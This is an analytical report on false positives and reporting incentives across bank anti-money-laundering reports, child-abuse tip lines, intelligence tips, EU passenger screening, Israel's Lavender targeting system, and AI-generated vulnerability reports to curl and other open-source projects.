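Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would double the cost of filing, and so double the fine at which the bank starts to report everything. He also concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder. That makes a bank more likely to be caught, which raises its expected penalty for any given fine.

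### Does the model fit the evidence?

Takáts found the pattern he expected in American data. FinCEN's fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks filed more reports every year, and regulators had begun to complain of "defensive filing". Yet prosecutions for money laundering declined after peaking in 1999, even though estimates he cites suggest that the amount of laundering stayed about the same.

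The timing fits the model only loosely. Prosecutions started to fall before the Patriot Act of 2001 tightened the rules and before FinCEN began to levy these fines, although other penalties for laundering had been rising since 1996. Prosecutors may also have shifted their attention to other crimes. The data cover only one country and a few years, so it is hard to tell the model apart from such explanations.

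Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at Italian banks that the authorities had inspected with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially if the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This counts against the idea that pressure always produces useless reports, but it is compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure helps as long as banks are monitoring too little.

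The model's least realistic assumption is that a report carries no details. Real SARs describe what the bank saw, and investigators can search them for a name or an account. A large number of poor reports therefore won't make the good ones worthless, although it does in the model's extreme case. But poor reports can still make the good ones harder to find for anyone who has to choose which to open first.

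The incentive Takáts described has probably become stronger. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in only three cases, including one against TD Bank. Those penalties cover more kinds of failure than the early fines did, so the amounts are not strictly comparable.

Governments are now changing the reporting rules. FinCEN estimates that its deregulatory efforts will save $10 billion, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026). The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority is consulting on common standards for reports, according to AMLP Forum's *NCA issues latest edition of the SARs Reporter booklet*. In Takáts's model, however, making reports cheaper to file encourages over-reporting unless fines also fall.

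### Tests of pooled data

Launderers often move money through several banks, so no single bank can see the whole scheme. Pooling the banks' data should help detect these schemes, and the BIS Innovation Hub has tested this in two projects. Both used synthetic data. The researchers created the customers, payments and crimes, so they knew which accounts were used for laundering.

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* simulated payments between 29 institutions in six countries. It compared machine-learning models that analysed pooled data with separate banks that used fixed rules. The best arrangement, which pooled data across borders, found about 75% of the launderers, three times as many as the separate banks, and produced 80% fewer false positives.

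Those figures overstate the value of the data because the method changed too. A fairer comparison is between two of the machine-learning arrangements. Pooling data only within each country found about 60% of launderers, so pooling across borders added about 15 percentage points.

Project Hertha, run jointly with the Bank of England, separated the two effects better. It simulated 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. Each bank could see everything about its own customers, while the payment system operator could see payments across all banks, but only their basic details. In every test, the models flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts.

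| Who chose the accounts | Illicit accounts found | Of which new kinds of scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 44% | 33% |
| Payment system alone | 39% | 31% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 49% | 41% |

The last column gives the share found among accounts in types of schemes that were absent from the training data. The number of flags stayed the same, so each additional illicit account flagged replaced an innocent one. The pooled data therefore made the banks' lists modestly more accurate.

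Banks did worse than before when they relied on the payment system's scores instead of their own. Taking the higher of the two scores for each account, which resembles the OR rule, helped less than training a model on past cases to learn when to trust each score. The project also tried models that looked for unusual patterns without any examples of confirmed crime. With these models, the payment system found only 6% of the illicit accounts, and between 92% and 95% of its flags were false.

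Real banks would probably gain less. Experts designed the simulated schemes, and the models learned from reliably labeled examples, while a real bank knows the truth about only the few accounts that someone has investigated. The simulation also left out business accounts. The BIS Innovation Hub calls for real-world trials of pooled data.

Incentives could also cancel the gain. Project Hertha's banks dropped some of their old flags to make room for better ones. A bank that fears a fine for each launderer it misses might instead keep all its old flags and add every account that the payment system flags as risky. Its list could then nearly double, even though it could have used the same data to find more crime without lengthening the list.

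### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Online platforms report suspected child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit that runs a clearing house called the CyberTipline. US law requires companies to report abuse they become aware of, but lets them choose whether to scan for it. NCMEC labels the files, tries to work out where the offence took place and passes the report to the police there. About 77% of reports concern users outside the United States.

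Companies can search for abuse images in two ways. The safer way is to compare each file's *hash*, a short code computed from the file, with a list of hashes of known images. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 78 companies use its list, which now has over 12.1 million hashes, and its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash. Matching seldom flags an innocent image if the list is correct, but it can't find an image that nobody has reported.

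To find new abusive images, a company needs a classifier, a model that estimates from the image itself whether it shows abuse. Very few uploads show abuse, so even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes can flag more innocent images than abusive ones.

The value of a correct flag also differs between the two methods. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which only 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which only 7.3 million were unique. Images of one child have appeared over 1.4 million times in 20 years. A new copy of a known image can still lead police to another person who shares such material, but it seldom reveals a child who wasn't already known to be in danger. A previously unseen image may reveal one, which can justify the classifier's extra false flags.

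In 2025, NCMEC passed on more than 18.8 million reports as "referrals", which contain enough information for the police to act on, and labelled more than 4.5 million as "informational". An informational report may be true but lack details, or it may concern a viral image that many people have already reported. The two figures add up to more than the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received that year, so they can't be shares of that total. NCMEC also identified about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent.

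### Why the yearly totals are hard to compare

The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. According to Fight the New Drug, an American anti-pornography campaign group, NCMEC does not regard this as a fall in abuse, because platforms had changed their behaviour and NCMEC had started letting them bundle reports about the same viral content. The total rose to 21.3 million in 2025, but different kinds of report changed for different reasons.

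| Kind of report | Change from 2024 to 2025 | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Financial sextortion | Up 37%, to 137 a day | More crime |
| Online enticement of children | Up 158%, to 1.4 million | New duty to report |
| Child sex trafficking | Up 323% | New duty to report |
| Suspected material in Amazon's AI training data | More than 1.1 million in 2025 | More data scanned |

The REPORT Act of 2024 began requiring companies to report enticement and trafficking in the same way as abuse images. NCMEC says the trafficking figures now give a more realistic picture of a crime that was already happening. If so, reports increased because companies now include cases they used to leave out, not because the standard for reporting became looser.

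In financial sextortion, someone tricks a teenager, usually a boy, into sending a sexual image and then demands money. Part of the rise may be due to the new duty under the REPORT Act, because these cases count as enticement. But the Act places no duty on victims, and reports directly from victims of any kind of exploitation more than doubled to over 5,700. AP's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder* (2026) also describes a surge in the crime. Greater awareness could explain some of this, but more crime is probably the main cause.

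Amazon's reports came from checks of its AI training data and contained nothing that could help the police find an offender or a victim. They also make the overall total misleading. Enticement reports rose by roughly 0.9 million between 2024 and 2025, while the total rose by only 0.8 million. If most of Amazon's 1.1 million reports were new in 2025, all other reports combined must have fallen by about a million.

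Losing data can also reduce the number of cases a system flags. Fortune (2026) described internal documents in which Meta employees calculated that encrypting Facebook Messenger would affect the company's ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases. End-to-end encryption prevents a company from reading its users' messages, so reports can fall sharply while the amount of abuse stays the same.

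Counting is difficult even when the system is stable. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* notes that one image can lead to several reports and one report can cover many images. It adds that a company may report more because it has changed its automated moderation. NCMEC's *Data Insights* (2025) warns against using its figures to measure how common a crime is, how many children have suffered abuse or how many cases the police have opened.

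### What German police did with the reports

The BKA, Germany's federal police, publishes what happens to a report after it arrives. Staff first check whether the content is criminally relevant under German law. They then look for leads, identify the responsible local police force and pass the case on. The BKA received 55,635 reports from NCMEC in 2020 and almost four times as many in 2024. For 2023 and 2024, Germany's parliament also published the number of reports that passed the first check (Bundestag, 2025).

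| Year | Reports from NCMEC | Criminally relevant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180,287 | 89,336 | 49.6% |
| 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 | 51.7% |

About 48% of the reports in 2024 were not criminally relevant, according to a 2025 joint statement by Germany's interior ministry (BMI), federal police (BKA) and commissioner on child abuse (UBSKM). This is not the share of false positives. American companies apply American law and their own rules, so a report can be correct by their standards without describing a crime in Germany.

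The number of reports grew by 14% in a year, and the number of relevant reports grew by 19%. The increase in relevant reports was 17,017, or 67% of the total increase of 25,441, a higher share than among the older reports. This is the opposite of what Takáts's model predicts for a system in which companies report more and more doubtful cases. However, the figures cover only one year and one country, and the mix of crimes may have changed. The German count also rose in the same year that NCMEC's total fell by over 40%, so the global total is a poor measure of a particular police force's workload.

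Even relevant reports can far outnumber the cases that local police receive. Holger Münch, the head of the BKA, said that the 205,000 reports in 2024 led it to forward cases to state authorities about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. Several reports may concern the same person, so these figures do not mean that 90,000 relevant reports were useless.

Münch wants internet providers to record which customer used which internet address and keep those records for three months. The police currently identify a suspect from about 75% of leads, and he expects this to rise to 95% with the new records. The records would help the police resolve reports they already have instead of adding new ones. They would also give the police more data about many innocent people, which is a serious objection.

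The number of cases police complete has not kept pace with the growth in reports. UBSKM gives 42,854 cases involving child abuse images in 2024 and 41,677 in 2025. Some of these cases come from sources other than NCMEC, and the total depends on how many the police have time to investigate. The figures therefore can't show whether crime fell or useful reports went unanswered.

### Complaints about poor tips

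In a 2026 trial in New Mexico, state officials described many of Meta's tips as "trash". Ravi Sinha, the company's head of child safety policy, blamed the federal reporting law for the number of tips (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). Both sides may be right. The officials had to deal with reports they couldn't use, and a company that fails to report a real case risks far more than one that sends a useless tip.

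The outcome of the trial may strengthen that incentive. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice (2026), the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March 2026, and by August the total had reached $942 million, along with five years of supervised reform. The state had sued over the design of Meta's products and misleading statements about them, not over a failure to report. But a company that could lose this much money for seeming careless about children has little reason to raise its threshold for reporting.

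Other complaints concern missing details more than false alarms. In over 10% of the reports companies sent in 2025, NCMEC could not tell where the offence had taken place. It listed 12 companies for which this was true of more than half their reports, including Amazon AI Services, Grindr, Zoom and Elon Musk's X.AI. The US Senate Judiciary Committee is investigating eight companies, including Meta and Roblox, over reports that lacked important details, according to ThreatCluster's *NCMEC reports surge in child exploitation linked to AI*.

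A report without a location may describe a real crime, so raising the threshold would not solve the problem. The company has to send more of what it knows about the cases it already flags. This can work quickly. NCMEC says that Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI had significantly improved their reports by early 2026, making more of them useful to the police or to the hosting companies that can remove the images.

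## Official reviews and press investigations of intelligence and military systems

Intelligence agencies and armed forces rarely publish operating records, so outsiders rely on court cases, leaks, anonymous officials and inspectors with access to secret files. The best evidence concerns the phone and email tips that the US National Security Agency (NSA) sent to the FBI, because government inspectors examined the files and much of their report is now public. Official counts and a court judgment cover the European Union's matching of air passengers against police databases, but there is little information about what happened to people after the first human check. Most of what is public about Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants, comes from a few unnamed officers who spoke to one team of journalists, and the Israeli military disputes their account.

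### The NSA's tips to the FBI

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush let the NSA collect, without the usual warrants, some of Americans' international communications and bulk records of who had called or emailed whom. The programme was code-named Stellar Wind. According to a leaked working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General, analysts used the records to list the contacts of a suspected terrorist's phone number or email address, and typically the contacts of those contacts. They then decided which results to send to the FBI as tips.

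If each phone number has been in contact with 50 others, one suspect leads to 50 numbers at the first step and about 2,500 at the second, nearly all of them there for ordinary reasons. This search started from suspects, so its links were real contacts rather than the chance matches that Bonferroni's principle warns about, but a real contact can still be innocent. FBI agents in Seattle found that some of the suspicious calls from abroad came from a prepaid phone service in local shops, which people without a phone at home used to call relatives in America. Many customers had used the same phone that a terrorist may well have used.

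The New York Times' *Spy Agency Data After Sept. 11 Led F.B.I. to Dead Ends* (2006) first described the result, drawing on interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials. They said the FBI needed hundreds of agents to check thousands of tips a month, and virtually all the tips led to dead ends or innocent Americans. The officials were anonymous, some may have resented a rival agency's programme, and several admitted that they might not know of arrests overseas.

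In a secret review, the Offices of Inspectors General (2009) of five agencies largely confirmed their account. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2016) announced the release of further declassified versions after The New York Times sued. The Justice Department's part of the review describes a January 2006 study in which about 30 FBI analysts spent a week tracing a random sample of the tips received since 2001. They called a tip significant if it had led the FBI to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected terrorist or recruit an informant who could report on terrorists.

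| What happened to the tip | Share of sample |
|---|---|
| FBI headquarters did not send it to a field office | 28% |
| A field office received it but reported no result | 22% |
| A field office reported a result that was not significant | About 49% |
| Significant | 1.2% |

The FBI also checked every email tip from August 2004 to January 2006 and found none that was significant, although many of the investigations were still open. The government has blacked out the size of the sample and the total number of tips.

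The 1.2% figure could be too low. Half of the sample had no known result, and among the rest the share was about 2.4%. A tip that led the FBI to open a full investigation counted as significant only if one of the three outcomes followed, and the study mostly left out tips that field offices could use at their discretion. But the figure overstates how many new suspects the programme found, because some of the significant tips concerned people the FBI was already investigating.

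One useful tip in 80 is slightly better than the one in a hundred that Piatetsky-Shapiro thought would satisfy the police, so it is not obviously a bad rate. The FBI struggled with the tips because its agents couldn't tell which to start with. They often did not know why a number was suspicious, how often it had been in contact with the foreign number or who else used that foreign phone. Unlike the air traffic controllers, they couldn't quickly judge an alert for themselves and had to investigate a person first. According to The New York Times, the NSA eventually responded to complaints by ranking its tips on a three-point scale, but field offices still found them unproductive.

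### The decision to check every tip

The FBI's workload also depended on the policy of its director, Robert Mueller, who told the inspectors that his philosophy after the attacks was that "no lead goes unaddressed". One supervisor told them that very few of the tips would have been a priority without their special status. A former prosecutor told The New York Times that a trained investigator would never have pursued such leads in normal times.

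The FBI also changed its procedures to accommodate weak tips. Justice Department rules required agents to have enough evidence to open a national security investigation before they could send a national security letter, which the FBI uses to demand a customer's details from a phone company without a court order. Agents complained that the tips did not contain enough evidence. From July 2003, headquarters issued the letters itself, using an administrative file instead of an investigation, which broke FBI policy. The inspectors accepted that the officials involved believed they had sufficient grounds. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the Justice Department later created a new kind of investigation, called an assessment.

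The new data gave the NSA more links to report, while the FBI's leaders lowered the suspicion needed to investigate someone. Either change would have increased the number of innocent people agents investigated. Nobody has published an estimate of how many investigations the new data would have led to under the old rules, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from each change. But the FBI's change must have mattered a great deal if supervisors would otherwise have set most of the tips aside.

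Officials defended the data and the policy. Mueller told the inspectors that he would not dismiss a programme because only a small share of its tips were useful. When The New York Times asked former NSA director Bobby Inman about the complaints, he asked whether anyone had a better method. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the programme began, told the inspectors that the FBI had treated the tips as certain when they were only "narrow threads". He also thought the programme had helped show that fewer terrorists were hiding in the United States than the government had feared.

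Hayden's last argument is reasonable in principle, because a search that finds nothing is evidence that there is little to find, though how strong depends on the search's sensitivity, which nobody knows. His remark about narrow threads is also a criticism of how the two agencies worked together, because if the NSA knew that its tips were weak, the FBI needed to know how weak.

The inspectors concluded that Stellar Wind had been valuable in some cases but had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Agents called it "one tool of many" and could seldom name an investigation that had depended on it. The NSA spent about $146 million on the programme from 2002 to 2006, not counting FBI agents' time, and the FBI kept personal information on many people it had found to have no link to terrorism. Because the bulk collection of records continued under court orders, the inspectors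 recommended that the FBI regularly assess whether it should investigate every lead.

### Matching air passengers in the EU

An EU directive requires airlines to send booking records, called passenger name records, to a special unit in each member state. Computers compare the records with police databases and fixed criteria for suspicious travel, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would normally choose. Staff must review each match before passing it to the police or another authority.

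The European Commission (2020) published the share of passengers whom computers flagged and the share who were still flagged after review. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) gives German figures for 2019, and the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* gives them for 2024.

| Place and year | Computer matches | Left after human review | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
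| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | 84% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | 81% |
| Germany, 2019 | 111,588 | 1,960 | 98% |
| Germany, 2024 | 207,409 | About 90,000 | 57% |

The share of passengers flagged across the EU more than doubled in a year, but reviewers rejected about the same proportion of matches, so the system did not become noticeably less precise. Countries were still building up their systems, so the rise may reflect more complete matching rather than a looser standard.

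Not all the passengers whose matches reviewers kept were criminals. Reviewers can confirm that a passenger is the person named in an alert, or that a travel pattern deserves a closer look, but they can't establish guilt. The Commission presented the 0.11% as proof that the system is well targeted, and gave examples of its successes. In one, a previously unknown passenger matched criteria based on earlier drug smugglers and turned out to be carrying 4kg of heroin. Such examples show that the data can identify people who are on no watch list, but they don't show how often this happens.

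### The limits set in case C-817/19

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the directive in June 2022, in case C-817/19, after a challenge by the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group. Citing the Commission's document, the Court said that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches. The Commission's percentages support this for 2018, but the share for 2019 was slightly below five in six.

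The Court decided that the many false positives limited the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, since the system had identified some passengers who were a real risk. It added that this suitability essentially depends on the human review working properly. In effect, the judges accepted low precision at the first stage because human review removes most of the errors before anyone acts on them.

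The Court then restricted what the first stage may use. National units may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have placed under alert. The Court rejected a broader reading of the directive that would have let the units search any database they considered relevant, including those intelligence agencies keep for other purposes. It also ruled out machine-learning systems that change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human review. It reasoned that staff might be unable to work out why such a system had flagged someone, which would make their review pointless.

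The fixed criteria must also include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour, not only those that count against her. This addresses the problem of sources that can only incriminate. For example, a one-way ticket paid for in cash may look suspicious, but much less so if the passenger makes the same trip to work every month.

The judgment also reduced the number of cases. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), explains that a country may process records of flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. According to the legal commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the Court cut the time countries may keep ordinary passengers' records from five years to six months.

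The Commission had argued that keeping records for five years would make the system more accurate, because staff could test their criteria against normal travel over several seasons and so flag fewer innocent people. This is plausible, since old records would help staff set the criteria without adding new reasons to suspect anyone. The shorter period protects passengers' privacy but may make the system less accurate.

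### Later figures from Germany

In Germany, the share of matches that survived review rose from about 2% in 2019 to about 43% in 2024. Some of this apparent improvement is probably due to a change in how officials count. Germany's 98% rejection rate in 2019 was far above the EU-wide rate, even though every country was supposed to apply the same two-stage process.

Many of the early errors came from similar names. As *Passenger data at German police* explains, booking records often lack a date of birth, so a computer can't distinguish a wanted man from someone who shares his name. Airlines separately collect passport details, which include dates of birth, and the Bundestag expects new EU rules on sending those details to increase the amount of processing. If officials use the passport details to check identities, the system could process more data and flag fewer people.

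German authorities processed 548 million booking records in 2024, covering about 153 million passengers. heise online's *BKA* reports 1,525 arrests in its headline, or about one for every 59 matches that passed review. This ratio does not measure precision, because an alert may call for a search, a covert check or a refusal of entry instead of an arrest. The German federal budget funds 217 posts to run the system. If half of those employees had reviewed the 2024 database matches, they would have had about 50 minutes for each, so such review is at least feasible with this staffing.

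### Lavender and the Gospel

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, published with the news site Local Call in April 2024, describes a far less careful review in Israel's war in Gaza. The article relies on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose claims Fortune (2024) said it could not verify. According to these officers, the Lavender system scores people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that the army knew about 10% of these marks were errors.

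The officers said the army had checked a sample of the people marked and found that 90% were linked to Hamas. This figure is a precision, although press reports often call it accuracy. If Lavender had instead wrongly marked 10% of the innocent people in Gaza, which had over two million inhabitants, the list would have contained more than 200,000 names.

A precision of 90% is high compared with most of the systems in civilian use, but if it applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The precision may not have been the same across the whole list. One officer told +972 Magazine that the number of people marked changed constantly, depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the army used a broader definition, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

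An accuracy check no longer applies once the threshold is lowered. Suppose the army checked a list of 20,000 names and found it 90% correct, then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 names, of which 60% were correct. Precision over all 37,000 names would be 76%, and about 8,800 people would be on the list by mistake. These figures are hypothetical because nobody has published Lavender's precision at different thresholds.

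The officers said that before the war, the army used the procedure for targeting a named person at home only against senior commanders, but that after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, it extended this to fighters of any rank. The army also let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the system had chosen each person. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the investigation, told Democracy Now! that the killing of entire families resulted from the targeting systems combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy.

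None of these decisions required new data. A commander could have used the same surveillance records and scores to list a few hundred senior figures or tens of thousands of people. But the data and software made the broad policy practical, since human analysts could hardly have compiled 37,000 individual files in a few weeks. Still, the army's own choices better explain its use of such a long list than the added data does.

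### Twenty seconds of review

The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about five weeks of full-time work. The check could show that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but it could not catch the most important kind of error, which was wrongly classing a man as a militant. Even with more time, reviewers might have deferred to the machine, as in the experiments on automation bias.

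The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes reports of another system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to his family. Marking one person by mistake could therefore also lead to the deaths of several others who had never been on any list.

The Gospel, known in Hebrew as Habsora, recommends buildings, rather than people, as targets. Common Dreams, citing +972 Magazine, reports that it can generate dozens of targets in a day. According to The Conversation, it does so "almost automatically". The Gospel has no public error rate, and even defining an error would be difficult because a building can contain both a weapons store and homes.

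In a statement quoted in International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and called some of the claims baseless. It described its software as information management tools that help analysts gather and examine intelligence from several sources. However, Nover writes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny to CNN that Lavender exists.

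Both sides could agree that software compiled information about people in Gaza and that officers then approved the strikes, but they disagree about whether the officers reached their own conclusions. Lavender aided analysts' work, and its error rate matters less, if they independently examined the intelligence on each person. But if they spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was a man, Lavender in practice made the decision. Records of how long each review took and how many names the officers rejected could settle this, but the military has not released any.

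### Missed cases and unconfirmed outcomes

None of these systems has a published sensitivity. The FBI never learned how many terrorists its tips had failed to reveal, and European governments don't know how many dangerous passengers flew without triggering a match. Hayden told the Senate in 2006 that Stellar Wind would almost certainly have located two of the September 11 hijackers if it had existed earlier. This claim about sensitivity rests on two cases he chose with hindsight.

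Secrecy also kept results from the people who could have used them to improve the tips. According to the draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency had "minimal insight" into what the FBI and CIA did with its reports, and the FBI did not require field offices to report results until October 2004. For the first three years, NSA analysts had little chance to find out which of their tips were useless. It is unclear whether they began to accept weaker examples, as people without feedback did in the experiments on rare targets.

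Outcomes can be hard to confirm even with full access to the files. The FBI argued that its inquiries might have prevented plots from forming, which arrest counts would not show. The inspectors had trouble determining how much Stellar Wind had contributed even to the cases officials most often cited as successes, because each investigation drew on several kinds of intelligence.

In Gaza, using the list destroyed some of the evidence about its accuracy, because a man killed in an air strike cannot contest being marked as a militant. Unless someone investigates his death independently, the army's records may continue to list him as one, with nothing to distinguish a wrong mark from a correct one. A passenger stopped by mistake can show a passport, and a parent who wrongly loses Child Benefit can send in a school letter, so their cases eventually count as false positives.

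## Reports from AI systems that search code and review AI output

A claim that a program has a flaw is usually easier to check than a claim that a man is a militant, because anyone with the code can run it to test the claim. Open-source projects publish their code and discuss many of their security reports in public. Their accounts show what happened once AI models made such reports easy to write.

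### AI-written reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Daniel Stenberg founded it and leads the small team that maintains it. The project used to pay a bounty for reports of real vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit. During 2025 it received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. LWN, a news site about Linux, describes what Stenberg tried. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. According to Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, the share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. curl ended the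 bounty in January 2026.

The incentive resembled the one in Takáts's model of bank reporting. Senders lost almost nothing by submitting a false report and might earn money from a true one, so it made sense to submit whatever a model produced.

The reports then got much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that junk had stopped being a problem in March. The share of reports that were confirmed had recovered to 15% or 16%, slightly above its 2024 level, although almost every reporter now used AI. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Later in the year, he estimated that an average of about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs with no security risk.

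These figures suggest that for every 100 reports curl received in 2025, it received 200 in the spring of 2026. Perhaps five of the 100 were vulnerabilities. Of the 200, about 31 were vulnerabilities, 86 were ordinary bugs and 83 were neither. So the team learned of about six times as many vulnerabilities, but the number of mistaken reports may hardly have fallen. The mistakes were at least more reasonable, and Stenberg blamed several of them on unclear documentation in his weekly email of April 11, 2026.

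The better reports also took more work. The team can close a false report once it has seen the error, but for a true one it has to write a patch, find out when the flaw appeared and publish an advisory. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that he spent almost all his time on them. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Since October 26, it has asked people to file all but the most serious reports in public, where outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg describes this process in *Scrutinize our assessments*.

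Better tools probably explain more of the improvement than the end of the bounty does. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, and curl's decision to stop paying can't have affected those projects. They were responding to an informal poll on social media, so their answers can't show how large the change was elsewhere.

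### Vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs

Anthropic runs a free service that scans important open-source projects for security flaws. On November 5, it sent curl a list of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the curl team judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, so its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

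The list's precision is therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for real problems of any kind. The scanner was good at finding mistakes in the code but poor at identifying which ones mattered. Many of the mistakes involved combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. The team had also raised its standard for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability, so the 11% is not strictly comparable with the 15% or 16% from the spring.

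Other AI-assisted searches of curl produced similar lists. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted one. In June, a security engineer who was probably using OpenAI's models listed 22 issues. The team had accepted one of them as a vulnerability when Stenberg sent his weekly email on June 12, 2026.

These rates are a poor measure of the searches' value. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's scanner found a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. Stenberg considers an attack very difficult, but he ranks the flaw among curl's worst in a long time. The team brought its next release forward to fix it, along with 21 less serious vulnerabilities that he counts in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities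 in 2026, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to early May.

### Bounties that stopped

The Internet Bug Bounty used donations to pay people who found flaws in widely used open-source software. HackerOne, which runs the program, stopped accepting submissions on March 27 (HackerOne, 2026). Agarwal attributes the pause to too many reports to sort through, but HackerOne wrote in its notice that AI-assisted research had changed the balance between finding flaws and fixing them, and didn't mention false reports.

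The programme's rules support HackerOne's account. The programme paid only for flaws that a project had already confirmed, fixed and made public, so the project's maintainers would have rejected most of the junk first. Finders received 80% of each reward and the projects 20%, which is a poor split if too few people are available to fix flaws. The pause also ended payments at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript. Node.js has no bounty budget of its own but still accepts reports, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

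The improvement at curl was real and probably widespread, but some programmes were still struggling with junk reports late in the year. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). In October, Google stopped taking reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Part of the difference may be that Google had been offering money for reports and curl no longer was.

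### Why project-wide scanners raise false alarms

Maintainers usually see only the reports that somebody chose to send. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what the tools themselves produce. In the revised version, the researchers ran five specialised detectors built on language models, two general coding agents and four traditional scanners on 24 active open-source projects. Of the 6,442 warnings they sampled, 5,896 (92%) were false.

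That figure combines results from good and bad tools. The lowest share of false warnings was 9% for C and C++ code and 32% for Java code. The traditional scanners also produced many false warnings, so language models did not create the problem.

Li and colleagues then sorted the false warnings by cause. In 3,734 of them, or 63%, the tool had misclassified the role of a point in the program, for example by treating harmless data as something an attacker could control. Another 861 arose because the tool did not follow the code far enough from one function into the next, so it could miss a safety check elsewhere. In 543, it missed an important step in complicated code.

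More context could have eliminated many of the 861, much as the right document eliminated an AI judge's false complaints. It would help less with the largest group, where the tool misread code it already had. A precise description of how a project's own functions behave did improve detection substantially. Such a description is far less material than the whole project, but it bears directly on what the tools got wrong.

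The researchers inspected 355 reports by hand, which took over 150 hours. They then had OpenAI's Codex classify the rest and checked samples of its work. Codex was also one of the two coding agents being tested, so the comparison between tools may favour it slightly.

### The flaw that ten reviewers confirmed

A project could ask several AI agents to check each report before a person sees it. Agarwal, who hunts for software flaws with teams of agents, found that this can fail completely. In his first search of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, his team of more than 80 agents reported a "padding oracle". An attacker exploits this weakness by sending many altered copies of an encrypted message. If the program reacts differently when a copy decrypts into a properly formatted result, those reactions gradually reveal the original message.

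Ten agents assigned to review the claim all confirmed it. (Agarwal writes elsewhere in the paper that more than 80 endorsed it, but his detailed account describes ten dedicated reviewers.) Then another agent, which had not seen the discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two that should have produced different responses if the claim were true returned identical values, so an attacker could learn nothing from them.

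All the reviewers had assumed that a properly formatted result means the program has recovered the real key. This is true of the original message, but an altered copy that passes the format check yields a wrong key. That key fails the next check, and an outside observer can't tell this failure from a failed format check. By Kohli's formula for effective votes, ten reviewers who always make the same mistakes count as one vote.

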